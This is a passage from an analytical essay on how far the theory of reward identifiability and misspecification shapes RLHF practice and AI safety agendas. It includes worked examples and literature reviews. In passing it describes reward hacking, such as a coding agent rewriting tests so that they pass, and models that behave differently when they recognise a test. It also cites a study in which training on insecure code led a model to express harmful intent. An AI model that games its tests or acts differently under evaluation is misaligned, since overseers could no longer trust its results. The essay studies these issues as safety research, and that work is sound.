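| Rafailov and colleagues, on DPO | None on identifiability | The same kind of argument, credited to statistics |
| *RewardBench* and *RewardBench 2* | Neither EPIC nor STARC | None |

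A raw citation count would treat the first four rows alike, but the papers in them don't all depend equally on the theory. Without the citations, the survey would still have three other reasons for interactive feedback, while Lang and colleagues' paper would lose the case it generalises.

The rows without citations also need careful interpretation. DPO appeared in 2023, so Rafailov and colleagues could have cited the identifiability results of Skalse and colleagues. The first version of the InstructGPT paper could not have cited them, because it appeared in the same month as those results, March 2022. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and the two papers from 2021 were available by then, but the results on misspecified models and STARC did not exist yet. Part of DeepSeek-R1's training used rule-based rewards for maths and had no raters to model, so for that part we could not infer from a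 missing citation whether the developers knew the theory.

### A textbook with other ancestors

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives some idea of what newcomers to the field learn. The February 2026 edition traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and its chapter on preferences goes from the logic of utility to reward functions. The book also has chapters on reward modelling and over-optimisation, and a section on biases in collecting preference data. No heading in the table of contents mentions identifiability or misspecification.

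Lambert does discuss the practical problem. He writes that the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", and that training therefore needs regularisation, meaning restraints such as the KL penalty. He also warns of length bias.

Regularisation limits how far a wrong reward shifts a model, but it can't reverse the error. For example, the raters' length bias leads the engineer to infer rewards of 0 for the better reply and 0.5 for the longer one. If the reference model writes both equally often, the trained model writes the longer, worse reply 73% of the time with β = 0.5. Raising β to 2 reduces this to 56%, but even the strongest penalty can't bring it below 50%, the rate without training. The theory of misspecification is relevant earlier, when the engineer chooses which behavioural model to fit to the comparisons.

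### A small audience on the forum

In February 2025 Joar Skalse, who was finishing a doctorate at Oxford, tried to widen the theory's audience with a sequence of posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The opening post, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, covers questions such as how to measure the difference between two reward functions, which learning methods converge to a good reward function, and how sensitive those methods are to false assumptions. Skalse wrote that the research had proved very tractable but that "not many people work on it", and offered the sequence as a starting point for anyone wanting to join.

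The follow-up posts scored between 9 and 19 points on LessWrong. Readers vote on posts there, established users' votes count for more, and popular posts earn hundreds of points. The low scores suggest that few people voted, but they don't measure how many people read the posts or later used what they read.

When Skalse introduced the agenda to newcomers, he listed seven papers as his own contributions to it. He left out *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, although one of the agenda's main questions is how similar two goals must be to avoid hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues cite that paper three times in their introduction.

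### One result under several names

Citations in this literature are hard to count accurately because the same result can appear under different names and dates. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem dates from 2017, but Kaufmann and colleagues list it as Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018. The identifiability paper by Skalse and colleagues came out as a preprint in 2022 and in conference proceedings in 2023. An index that does not merge these versions will undercount citations to both papers.

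Citations can also shift from earlier papers to a later one. Skalse and Abate's journal paper of July 2026 combines four earlier papers, including the identifiability paper and STARC. Skalse had already recommended it in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* to anyone who planned to read all four in detail. Readers who take that advice may cite the journal paper instead of the four earlier ones. The journal paper has been out for less than five months, which limits how many citations it could have received.

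Citations of older results may have nothing to do with identifiability, and a citation index would not show this. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, cite the 1999 paper that introduced potential shaping, but only for the practice of changing a sparse reward so that an agent can learn from it more easily.

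## Do safety agendas and strategy essays draw on the theory?

Google DeepMind's public safety agenda cites none of the core results on identifiability or misspecification. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute write about a hidden true reward, but they credit other sources or none. There is better evidence that the strategy essays used the theory. In 2018 Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind agenda, used the theorem on irrational agents to argue that learning everything a person values was probably too hard to be the basis of a safety plan.

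### What "misspecified" usually means

Safety researchers often call a reward "misspecified" when they mean only that it is the wrong reward. Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent a point for every unit test it passes, and the agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The reward is wrong, but the engineer wrote it by hand instead of inferring it from anyone's choices. No behavioural model was involved, so Skalse and Abate's theorems don't apply. They do apply in the case of the raters who overvalue length, because there a false assumption about how people choose produces the wrong reward.

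The meaning of "misspecification" can even change within one document. *Learning Theory* is a list of open problems that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published for outside researchers as part of its Alignment Project. It lists a misspecified reward signal among the things that can make a trained model unsafe. Later, "mis-specification" means that the true environment lies outside the set of environments that a learner considers possible. This is the statistician's meaning, which is closer to the theory's, except that the false assumption is about the world rather than about people.

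### DeepMind's plan to improve the raters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match or outperform 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first defence against a model with the wrong goals is better training, starting with "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge a model's work. People need this help because a capable enough model can give wrong answers that they fail to catch. The second defence, which includes monitoring and restricted access, should limit the harm if training fails.

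The theory of misspecification suggests correcting the engineer's model of the raters, whereas amplified oversight changes how the raters judge, so that the usual model is less wrong. Suppose an AI assistant points out padding, and the raters' bias toward the longer reply drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The better reply, worth 1, then wins 62% of comparisons against a long reply that seems to be worth 0.5, up from 38%. A Bradley-Terry fit now ranks the two correctly, although it halves the gap between them. The assistant only has to reduce the bias below the real difference in quality. If the better reply is ahead by only 0.3, a bias of 0.5 still reverses the ranking.

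The agenda's long bibliography includes several related papers on reward learning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred the preferences of people with false beliefs and inconsistent plans. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treated many kinds of feedback as noisily rational choices, an assumption of the kind that Skalse and Abate later examined. Each of these two papers, and each of three others, has a co-author who signed the DeepMind agenda.

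The bibliography does not include Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the papers led by Skalse, the results of Cao and colleagues, the EPIC paper, or Lang and colleagues' work on raters who see only part of what happened. It does list two other papers by Armstrong, on forecasting and on AI races, and one that Skalse co-wrote, on AI with formal safety guarantees.

Ignorance of the theory is an unlikely explanation, because several of the agenda's signatories co-wrote related work. Anca Dragan, the last-named author, co-wrote the studies of wrong human models by Chan and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, and she and Scott Emmons both co-wrote Lang and colleagues' paper. Among the other signatories, Shane Legg co-wrote the EPIC paper, and Tom Everitt co-wrote the result that Armstrong and Mindermann used in their argument about regret.

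Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer safety measures that a company could add quickly to its current training methods. They write that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". That doubt applies to only part of the theory of reward identifiability and misspecification. Centring a reward model's scores takes one extra term in a loss function, and engineers already do it. Correcting for what raters believe is much further off, because nobody has the belief matrix of a real person.

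They also expect AI progress to be gradual enough for them to test their methods and catch false assumptions. Testing will reveal a shared rater bias only if someone judges the model's work by a better standard than the raters used.

### Anthropic's hidden reward

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) comes closer to the theory's notation. It describes a proxy reward R, such as the verdicts of fallible raters, that makes systematic errors relative to a true reward R* that nobody can access. It compares the trained model to a student more intelligent than its teacher. If the model can predict the teacher's errors, R − R*, it may learn to give wrong answers that earn high marks. Anthropic's researchers would like methods that use the model itself to build a better proxy, R′.

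Anthropic credits nobody for this framework in the main text and had little need to, since the point is clear from the example of the student and the teacher without any theorems. Its R* is also easier to determine than the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In Anthropic's example, R* reflects whether an answer is correct, which an expert with enough time could often establish. But no amount of checking would establish whether raters who choose long replies want length or are biased toward it. A model that knows the facts could help judge whether answers are correct. Matthew Barnett has argued that models also know what people value, but that is a separate question.

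Anthropic researchers suggest testbeds that start from a known true reward, R*. In such a testbed, a researcher could use a STARC metric, one of the theorists' tools, to measure whether R′ is closer to R* than R was. This comparison is usually difficult because the true reward is unknown.

OpenAI offers less to examine. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the company's public alignment agenda as "None". Jan Leike and colleagues had published one for OpenAI in 2022, which relied on training models with human feedback and then using AI to help with evaluation and research. By 2025, according to Arb Research, much of OpenAI's public safety work was in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These describe tests of a particular model, so they would be an odd place to cite a theorem about reward learning.

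### The UK's question about identifiability

Of the agendas, only UK AISI's asks the theory's central question outright. The problem concerns rewards that depend on hidden facts about the world. People care about things like suffering or biodiversity, while a language model works with strings of tokens. In the formal version, the agent can't see the state of the world directly, and the true reward function R* depends on that state. The agent receives observations and perhaps some sparse feedback, such as preference comparisons. UK AISI then asks:

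1. Under what conditions do the agent's data determine R*?
2. If they do, how much data does the agent need to learn R* to a given accuracy?
3. If they don't, can the agent at least find lower and upper limits on R* that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions?

UK AISI credits the idea of hidden rewards to Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, and to Dogan and colleagues. A little earlier, it cites a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, apparently the one that defines reward hacking, but it doesn't cite their work on identifiability. It looks like researchers reached the same question by another route.

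Lang and colleagues had already answered a version of the first question with their condition on the rater's belief matrix. Their mathematics also bears on the third question, because if one change to the returns leaves the rater's choices the same, so does a change ten times as large. In the example of the assistant that installs software, adding 9 to the value of success with error messages off and subtracting 1 from the value of success with them on wouldn't affect the rater's choices, and neither would changes of 90 and 10. The data alone therefore set no limits on those two values, so any limits have to come from an extra assumption.

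Suppose an engineer is sure that every outcome is worth between −10 and 10, and has fixed the shared constant by convention. Success with error messages on must then be worth between 3.3 and 5.6, but success with them off could still be worth anything from −10 to 10. So an assumption that looks strong can narrow one value and not another, and an engineer who wants to rule out catastrophes would have to check which values it narrows.

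### How many researchers work on this?

Arb Research also estimated how many people, in full-time equivalents, work on each approach. It estimated 20 to 70 for "RL safety", the group that includes the theory of reward learning. For iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by optimising their output and includes RLHF, it estimated more than 500 "in some sense", mostly on companies' post-training teams. By these estimates, iterative alignment has at least seven times as many people as RL safety.

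These numbers are very rough. The reviewers, who are not specialists in most of the areas, spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The comparison also doesn't measure how many people use the theory, because an engineer on a post-training team who centres a reward model's scores counts toward the 500.

The figure for RL safety overstates how many people work on the theory itself. The entry links to Skalse's agenda and names Skalse, Abate and Farrugia-Roberts, but it also covers research on agents that ask for help to avoid irreversible mistakes and agents that pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. Two of the 11 works listed, by Fluri and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, are mainly about how well a learned reward predicts the policy that training produces. Probably well under 70 people, and possibly fewer than 20, prove theorems about identifiability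 and misspecification.

Google DeepMind is listed as a funder of RL safety, so it supports the wider area even though its agenda leaves out the theorems. A neighbouring entry, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, covers how AI assistants can learn what people want, and lists Skalse, Dragan and Stuart Russell. One of its five works, by Myers and colleagues, is about helping people without inferring their rewards.

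### The turn to RLHF came first

The main theorems appeared too late to explain why researchers turned from IRL to RLHF.

| Date | Warning or theorem | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Christiano's essay on goal inference | |
| February 2017 | Steinhardt and Evans on misspecification in IRL | |
| June 2017 | | Christiano and colleagues train agents on comparisons |
| December 2017 | Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in conference proceedings in 2018 | |
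| 2020 | EPIC | Reddit summaries |
| March 2022 | Skalse and colleagues on identifiability | InstructGPT |
| 2023–2024 | Skalse and Abate on misspecification; STARC; Lang and colleagues | RLHF is already standard for chatbots |

Only the earliest warnings could have contributed to the decision to learn from human comparisons. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that a model with false assumptions about people can predict their behaviour well and still be wrong about their values. But four months later, Christiano and colleagues justified comparisons on the more practical ground that people can't demonstrate everything they want. Hardly anyone could steer a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

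Chatbot developers had no IRL method to abandon. InstructGPT's training began with human-written demonstrations, but the model learned to imitate them directly, and nobody inferred a reward from them.

If the theorems had come earlier, they would have only partly supported the switch to comparisons. Comparisons leave less of the reward undetermined, but misspecification remains a problem.

### Christiano and Shah on learning a person's values

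In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), published two years before his work with colleagues on comparisons, Christiano argued that working out what a person wants would be difficult even with a complete record of what they would do in every possible situation. A model that predicts a chess player perfectly also predicts the player's blunders. Accurate prediction doesn't identify which moves were mistakes, and an AI would need to know that to pursue the player's goal more skilfully.

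Armstrong and Mindermann shared Christiano's starting point and thanked him in their paper. If either work influenced the other, the strategy essay probably influenced the theorem.

Shah brought these arguments together in *Value Learning*, a series of posts that began on the Alignment Forum in late 2018. The first part includes Christiano's essay, Steinhardt and Evans's warning, and a post by Armstrong that explains why one can assign any values at all to a person. Shah used them to assess what he called ambitious value learning, the plan to learn a utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes by how good they are) accurate enough for a superintelligent system to maximise safely.

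Shah's argument combines the two halves of the theory. Armstrong's result means that ambitious value learning needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and Steinhardt and Evans had warned of what happens when such assumptions are false. Shah concluded that ambitious value learning would be very hard, and spent most of the series on alternatives, including systems that don't maximise a long-term utility function and narrow value learning, where a system learns only what someone wants in a particular task.

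This is fully a cited use, because the results are premises in an argument about which research to pursue. An optimist could reply that the theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but that adding a few well-chosen assumptions might be enough. Shah tested this possibility.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated people plan, including their biases, and then used it to infer their rewards. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a learned one lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Shah and his co-authors concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of how people err.

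The DeepMind agenda cites this 2019 paper. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem may therefore have influenced the agenda without appearing in it, if Shah learned from the theorem in 2018 that a complete account of human values was the wrong goal. The agenda is consistent with that, since it relies on better oversight and a second line of defence in case training fails. But the short timelines that Shah and colleagues describe could have led them to the same plan without the theorem.

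### Casper and colleagues on the limits of RLHF

Casper, Davies and colleagues use more of the theory in their 2023 review of RLHF's problems than any of the agendas do. They treat the difficulty of representing a person's values with a reward function as a fundamental problem, meaning one that improvements to RLHF can't fully solve. In support they cite Hong and colleagues on the harm done by wrong models of people, and Skalse and Abate on false assumptions about how noisy people's choices are. Their use of "misspecification" includes the theory's technical sense.

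Safety agendas and strategy essays cite Skalse and colleagues' identifiability results to help explain why reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs. The citation doesn't quite fit chatbots, because their failures on such inputs come mostly from finite data or biased raters, not from the constant in the reward that even unlimited comparisons can't determine. The citation fits better for agents that act over many steps and may move to a new environment.

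The review uses the theory as a source of warnings, and its practical suggestions don't depend on any particular theorem. Still, it shows how widely people knew of these results. Its 32 authors include Dragan and David Lindner, who both signed the DeepMind agenda; Samuel Marks, who later worked at Anthropic; and Jacob Pfau, who later worked at UK AISI. They may not have read every paper it cites, but each of the three institutions has had someone on staff who signed a review explaining why the theorems matter for RLHF.

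### Byrnes on designing a reward function

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) asks which reward function would make a powerful AI care about people. He is responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, reinforcement learning researchers who expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience. They proposed that a neural network could turn measurements of the world into a reward suited to the user's goal, and that the user's reported satisfaction could help correct that reward. For a user who wants to get fit, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes objects that an AI could earn the same reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise.

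This is misspecification in the general sense, and Byrnes makes his case with examples. He adds that alignment researchers had understood nearly everything in his post fifteen years earlier, which would predate any of the theorems. The theory of reward learning does bear on one part of Silver and Sutton's proposal, the use of reported satisfaction, because that step infers what people want from what they report.

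Byrnes also thinks that the right reward function might not be enough. An agent that plans ahead relies on learned estimates of how good its plans are, and these estimates can differ from the reward in situations it hasn't met before. He compares this to people who never try an addictive drug because they expect to regret the addiction, even though the brain's reward system would favour the drug. No theorem about recovering a reward function from human choices covers this gap between the reward and what the agent ends up wanting.

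Byrnes calls his research "a bit of a lonely pursuit", since by his estimate more than 90% of researchers on the safety of advanced AI focus on language models. Later in 2025, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he called for more people to study how the choice of reward function shapes an agent's motives. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and he wants to know what in the brain's reward system produces them. Arb Research lists both posts under RL safety, alongside Skalse's work, but Byrnes and Skalse address different stages of the problem. An engineer can use an identifiability theorem to determine whether what a person wants an AI to do can be inferred from that person's choices, while Byrnes studies what reward signal during training would make the AI want to do it.

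## Why do some researchers regard the theory as niche?

The stated reasons for setting the theory aside are mostly passing remarks, and several of them come from the theorists themselves.

### Is reinforcement learning out of date?

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse writes that people sometimes ask why he works on reinforcement learning, since language models seem to have made it outdated. He grants much of this, because language models learn mainly by imitating examples, and reward is used only afterwards. He even thinks developers could get similar results without reward, by fine-tuning on more examples or by prompting.

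Skalse replies that every method other than training on rewards is limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that learns from the games of strong players may end up slightly better than any of them, because it can combine the best play of many people. To invent new strategies and outclass everyone, it needs something like a reward for winning. In February 2025, Skalse expected rewards to become important again once developers wanted language models to go beyond familiar work.

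That was already happening, since DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 a month earlier. But the chess example supports only part of Skalse's case. Known rules determine whether a chess game is won or a maths answer is correct, so nobody has to infer either reward from human choices. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that developers turn to preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. If most progress comes from tasks that a computer can check, reward learning could stay marginal even if rewards become central to AI.

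The theory matters most for tasks that no computer can check and nobody yet does well, such as designing a better school system. Human examples of such tasks aren't good enough to imitate, so the reward has to come from people's judgements. People are also more likely to misjudge unfamiliar work, so the reward is more likely to be misspecified.

Skalse adds that "reinforcement learning" can mean either a family of algorithms or the problem of choosing actions over time to earn a reward, and his agenda is about the problem. DPO, for example, uses no reinforcement learning algorithm, but it is meant to produce the same policy as RLHF, and a length bias in the raters affects it just as much.

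### Two fields with one problem

According to the current web edition of Lambert's textbook, reward modelling for RLHF and IRL have the same high-level problem statement, but their implementation and focus differ so much that researchers often treat them as "totally separate areas of study". Lambert seems unhappy with this convention. In his lecture he calls IRL "conceptually close but oddly absent from RLHF practice". Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, the publisher's overview of a chapter in the print edition, describes IRL as underused in large-scale work on language.

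Reward models and IRL algorithms are implemented differently. An engineer can write the textbook loss for a reward model in one line of code, and most of the remaining work is loading data and coordinating many processors. An IRL algorithm usually has to work out how a person would act under one candidate reward function after another, which means solving a planning problem many times. But Skalse and Abate deliberately stated their results in terms of behavioural models, so the results hold for any algorithm that makes the same assumption about people, and using different software does not protect a method if that assumption is false.

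Rawat (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writing that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense". An IRL researcher wants to explain someone's behaviour, whereas an RLHF engineer, on Rawat's account, solves two forward problems by learning a reward from human judgements and then finding a policy that earns a lot of it.

Rawat also gives the best reply. Citing Cao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues, Rawat concludes that the learned reward is only partially identified, and only for the kinds of replies that raters compared. RLHF can still produce useful policies, but the reward model is not a measure of what is good for people unless someone can justify interpreting it that way. Rawat also traces DPO back through IRL to the economist Daniel McFadden's model of choice, which suggests that the two fields are related.

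Whether the inverse view matters therefore depends on what the engineer wants. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish between using IRL to copy an expert and using it to find out what someone really wants, which is the main subject of their papers. If the goal is only to copy, the inferred reward can be wrong about the expert's intentions as long as it helps. RLHF seems closer to the second use, because training pushes the model towards replies that no rater has seen, and the reward model has to score those correctly too.

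Another likely reason for the theory's small audience is that so much of it is about IRL, which chatbot developers don't use. Skalse gives several reasons for this focus:

- People's ordinary behaviour would supply far more data than the comparisons that companies collect.
- Some safety researchers have plans that rely on IRL.
- Hard problems tend to force progress that is useful elsewhere. He calls this one a "research whetstone".

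He also writes that if errors in the inferred reward are not somehow proportional to errors in the behavioural model, "we should probably give up on IRL". He and Abate had by then proved that this proportionality is not guaranteed in general. A developer who never used IRL could reasonably take this as a reason to continue without it.

### When a reply is a single action

Patel and colleagues treat a language model's reply as one action in response to a prompt, after which the episode ends. They say this avoids assumptions about long-horizon dynamics, which are "not relevant for single-turn generation tasks". On this view, the theorem about discount factors doesn't apply to chatbots, because it needs an environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate call this requirement "very mild", since any interesting environment meets it, but most of the work on chatbots has used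 a setting that doesn't.

How much of the theory the single-action view removes depends on the result:

| Result | Single reply | Long agent task |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee if the discount factor is wrong | Does not apply | Can apply |
| No guarantee if the dynamics are wrong | Does not apply | Can apply |
| No guarantee if observed choices are slightly off | Applies | Applies |
| Noisy-choice model recovers the exact order of policies only if the error is in the temperature | Applies | Applies |
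| Assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error | Applies, except with one prompt and two replies | Applies |
| Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from weaknesses | Applies | Applies |
| Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined | Only a constant for each prompt | Depends on what raters compare |

So the objection rules out two dramatic results but doesn't affect most of the others, including those about raters who overvalue length. Patel and colleagues adopt the single-action view and still encounter ambiguity.

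The single-action view is harder to maintain when developers train models on long tasks, but length alone doesn't make the two missing results apply. As Rawat notes, even an ordinary reply is a sequence of tokens that the model chooses one at a time. The model only adds each token to the text, so an engineer can't be wrong about the dynamics, and there is no need to discount rewards within a reply.

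An agent's actions have less certain consequences. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup before making a new one, which saves time worth 1 to the rater. The rater believes that new backups never fail, and so prefers this step to the safer one by the full 1. The engineer assumes the rater knows that one backup in ten fails. If L is how bad losing the data would be for the rater, in the same units, the engineer expects a preference of 1 − 0.1 × L. The observed preference is 1, so the engineer concludes that L is zero and that the rater doesn't mind losing the data. The engineer can make this mistake even with a perfect model of how backups work, because the rater's choices depend on how the rater believes they work.

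The constants that are harmless in single replies can also cause trouble. Rawat gives an example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine. Raters compare the two options for a low-mileage engine and, separately, for a high-mileage one. DPO then fixes the undetermined constants by its own convention:

| | True reward: keep | True reward: replace | Recovered reward: keep | Recovered reward: replace |
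|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.24 | −1.26 |
| High mileage | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 in the first row and 0.7 in the second, for both the true and the recovered rewards. The recovered rewards are as good as the true ones for a one-off decision, which is the only case Rawat's calculation covers.

Now suppose the owner decides every month whether to replace the engine, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each month, a low-mileage engine that the owner keeps has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one, and a replacement always starts with low mileage. The best policy under the true rewards is to replace every high-mileage engine, but the recovered rewards favor never replacing one, because running a high-mileage engine now appears to earn more than running a low-mileage one. For an owner who starts with a high-mileage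 engine, this mistake reduces the total true reward from 4.3 to 2.0.

Some developers already score individual steps of reasoning. Lambert's textbook describes process reward models, which learn from labels such as 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral step and −1 for an incorrect step. An engineer who added up these scores would give 20 to a correct proof in 20 steps and 5 to an equally good proof in five. If correct steps scored 0, both proofs would score 0.

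Having raters compare whole tasks from start to finish can avoid these problems, because it treats a day's work as one large action. But the rater then has to judge a long record and will probably see only part of what happened, the problem Lang and colleagues studied. A wrong discount factor can also cause errors here if the rater cares less about the later stages of a task than the engineer assumes.

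### A condition that is hard to check

Even researchers who work on the theory complain that it is difficult to use. Skalse and Abate write that their full conditions for robustness are "rather opaque, and difficult to interpret", so they analyse special cases separately. They make the same complaint about Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's more hopeful result, which relies on a property called strong log-concavity. Hong and her co-authors did not establish whether that property should hold in typical cases.

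Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticize Skalse and colleagues' condition that every reward function that fits the data must give the same result for the task. They call this condition "difficult to apply" because it is hard to verify outside simple cases. They also object that it can only be met or not met, so one slightly different reward function is enough to violate it, even if acting on the wrong one would barely worsen the result.

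For example, suppose the data leave two reward functions possible:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward function 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The best reply is A under the first function and B under the second, so the data fail the test. But a model that always writes A loses at most 0.1.

Lazzati and Metelli propose to measure this loss and plan for the worst case:

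1. Collect all the reward functions that fit the data. They call this the feasible set.
2. For each available choice, such as a policy, calculate how much it would lose under each of those functions.
3. Pick the choice whose largest loss is smallest.

In symbols, if L(r, x) is the loss from choice x when the true reward function is r, the method picks the x that minimises

max over all r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

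The value at the minimum measures how much loss the ambiguity could still cause. The engineer can go ahead if that value is small enough, and otherwise needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

In the example, mixing the replies does slightly better than always writing A. A model that writes A 91% of the time and B 9% of the time loses about 0.09 under either function. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend an equal mixture of A and B for this example, which must be a slip, because it would lose 0.5 under the first function.)

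Rob-ReL is an algorithm that applies the idea to one kind of question, namely how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest answers that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint. In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice likes some objects on a three-lane road more than others. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, given one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single journeys.

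The true answer is 0.39, and the feedback is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate is 0.20, which is off by 0.19 and could be off by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could be off by up to 1.64. Rob-ReL's guarantee is still weak, but the engineer at least knows that the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers, because the range includes zero.

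This is a good answer to the complaint that the theory gives only yes-or-no answers, but it is less useful for language models. Alice's road has 12 states and three actions, and the theoretical limit on how much data Rob-ReL needs grows with the number of states and actions. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it covers only some problems in reward learning.

The method also assumes that the true reward function is in the feasible set, so it guards against ambiguity but not misspecification. Raters who overvalue length might usually choose the worse of two replies because it is longer. If the engineer records that reply as at least as good as the other, the set excludes the true reward function, and planning for the worst case among the remaining functions doesn't help.

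Lazzati and Metelli also defend many of the researchers who ignore partial identifiability. They put Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on comparisons among the papers where ignoring it does no harm, because every reward function that fits the data serves the purpose equally well. Problems arose when people used learned rewards for another purpose, such as acting in a new environment. An engineer who trains a chatbot on single replies may never need to check whether the reward functions that fit the data are equally suitable.

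How much the difficulty matters also depends on what people want from a theorem. Skalse doubts that purely empirical methods can give adequate assurance about very powerful AI, and he wants explicit guarantees with assumptions others can examine. A proof that no guarantee exists is valuable to him, but less valuable to an engineer who can train several versions of a model and keep the one that tests best.

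### What a model learns to pursue

Alignment researchers often distinguish between outer alignment (giving a system the right goal) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue that goal instead of something else that scored well in training). Skalse concedes that his agenda does not help with inner alignment, except perhaps by suggesting what to look for inside a network. He adds that inner alignment is plausibly the bigger problem, though he finds this unclear.

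The theory could succeed and still change little if the bigger problem is getting a model to adopt the goal that its reward expresses. Suppose developers have a 60% chance of choosing the right reward, and the model has an independent 20% chance of adopting the goal that the reward expresses. Both go well 12% of the time. A better theory of rewards that raised the 60% to 90% would bring this to 18%, whereas raising the 20% to 50% would bring it to 30%. These numbers are invented, and swapping the 60% and 20% would favour work on rewards. In either case both parts have to go well, since a model that faithfully pursued a reward learned from raters biased towards length would write long, bad replies.

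Other researchers still take misspecified rewards seriously. UK AISI lists a misspecified reward signal alongside a hidden optimiser, a part of the model that pursues a goal of its own. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, calls reward hacking "a chief concern in the modern field of AI alignment". It begins with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. The genie's mistake is to assume that people mean precisely what they say, which is a misspecified behavioural model. The story involves no inner failure, because the genie does exactly what Midas asked.

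The theory may also have more to offer on inner alignment than Skalse allows. Researchers can try to find out what a trained model pursues by inferring a reward from its behavior, as Patel and colleagues did. The same ambiguity then arises as when inferring a person's reward. A model that behaves well in every test may share its developers' goals, or its only goal may be to pass tests.

Researchers can study a model in ways that they cannot study a person, though. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour, but researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. They can also run copies of a model in as many environments as they like, which makes it easier to apply Cao and colleagues' proof that behaviour in two different environments can determine a reward. That proof assumes that the model chooses actions in a particular way and has the same goal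 in every environment, but a model that can recognise a test may behave as if its goal were different during the test.

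## Has scale answered the problem?

Scale has helped more with ambiguity than with misspecification. A large language model learns a great deal about what people value before any rater judges its replies, and this knowledge can resolve ambiguities that the raters' comparisons leave. It helps much less when the comparisons are biased and the engineer treats them as accurate.

### The argument from scale

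The argument has three steps:

1. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text, teaches it what people value and how they go wrong.
2. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, mostly selects among concepts that the model already has.
3. A modest amount of human data is therefore enough to pick out the right goal, even though many goals would fit that data equally well.

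Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes the best-known case for step 1. Barnett was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers had long warned that human values are complex and hard to specify. In a parable by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out of it.

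Barnett separated three problems. An AI might fail to understand what people value. It might understand but give people no reliable way to consult that understanding, for example because it lies or stays silent. Or it might give good answers when asked and still not care about acting on them. He argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the second problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he expected that people could soon use a model's answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

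*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), gives the fullest statement of step 2. To predict the next line of a story about two rivals for a job, a model has to keep track of what each rival wants and believes. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

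As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request is just following instructions. The code examples were the same in both cases, so the model's prior knowledge of people must have determined what it learned from them.

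Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. They note that post-training creates some new internal representations, and that these may be harder to interpret than those retained from pretraining, so researchers may be finding mostly the evidence that fits the account.

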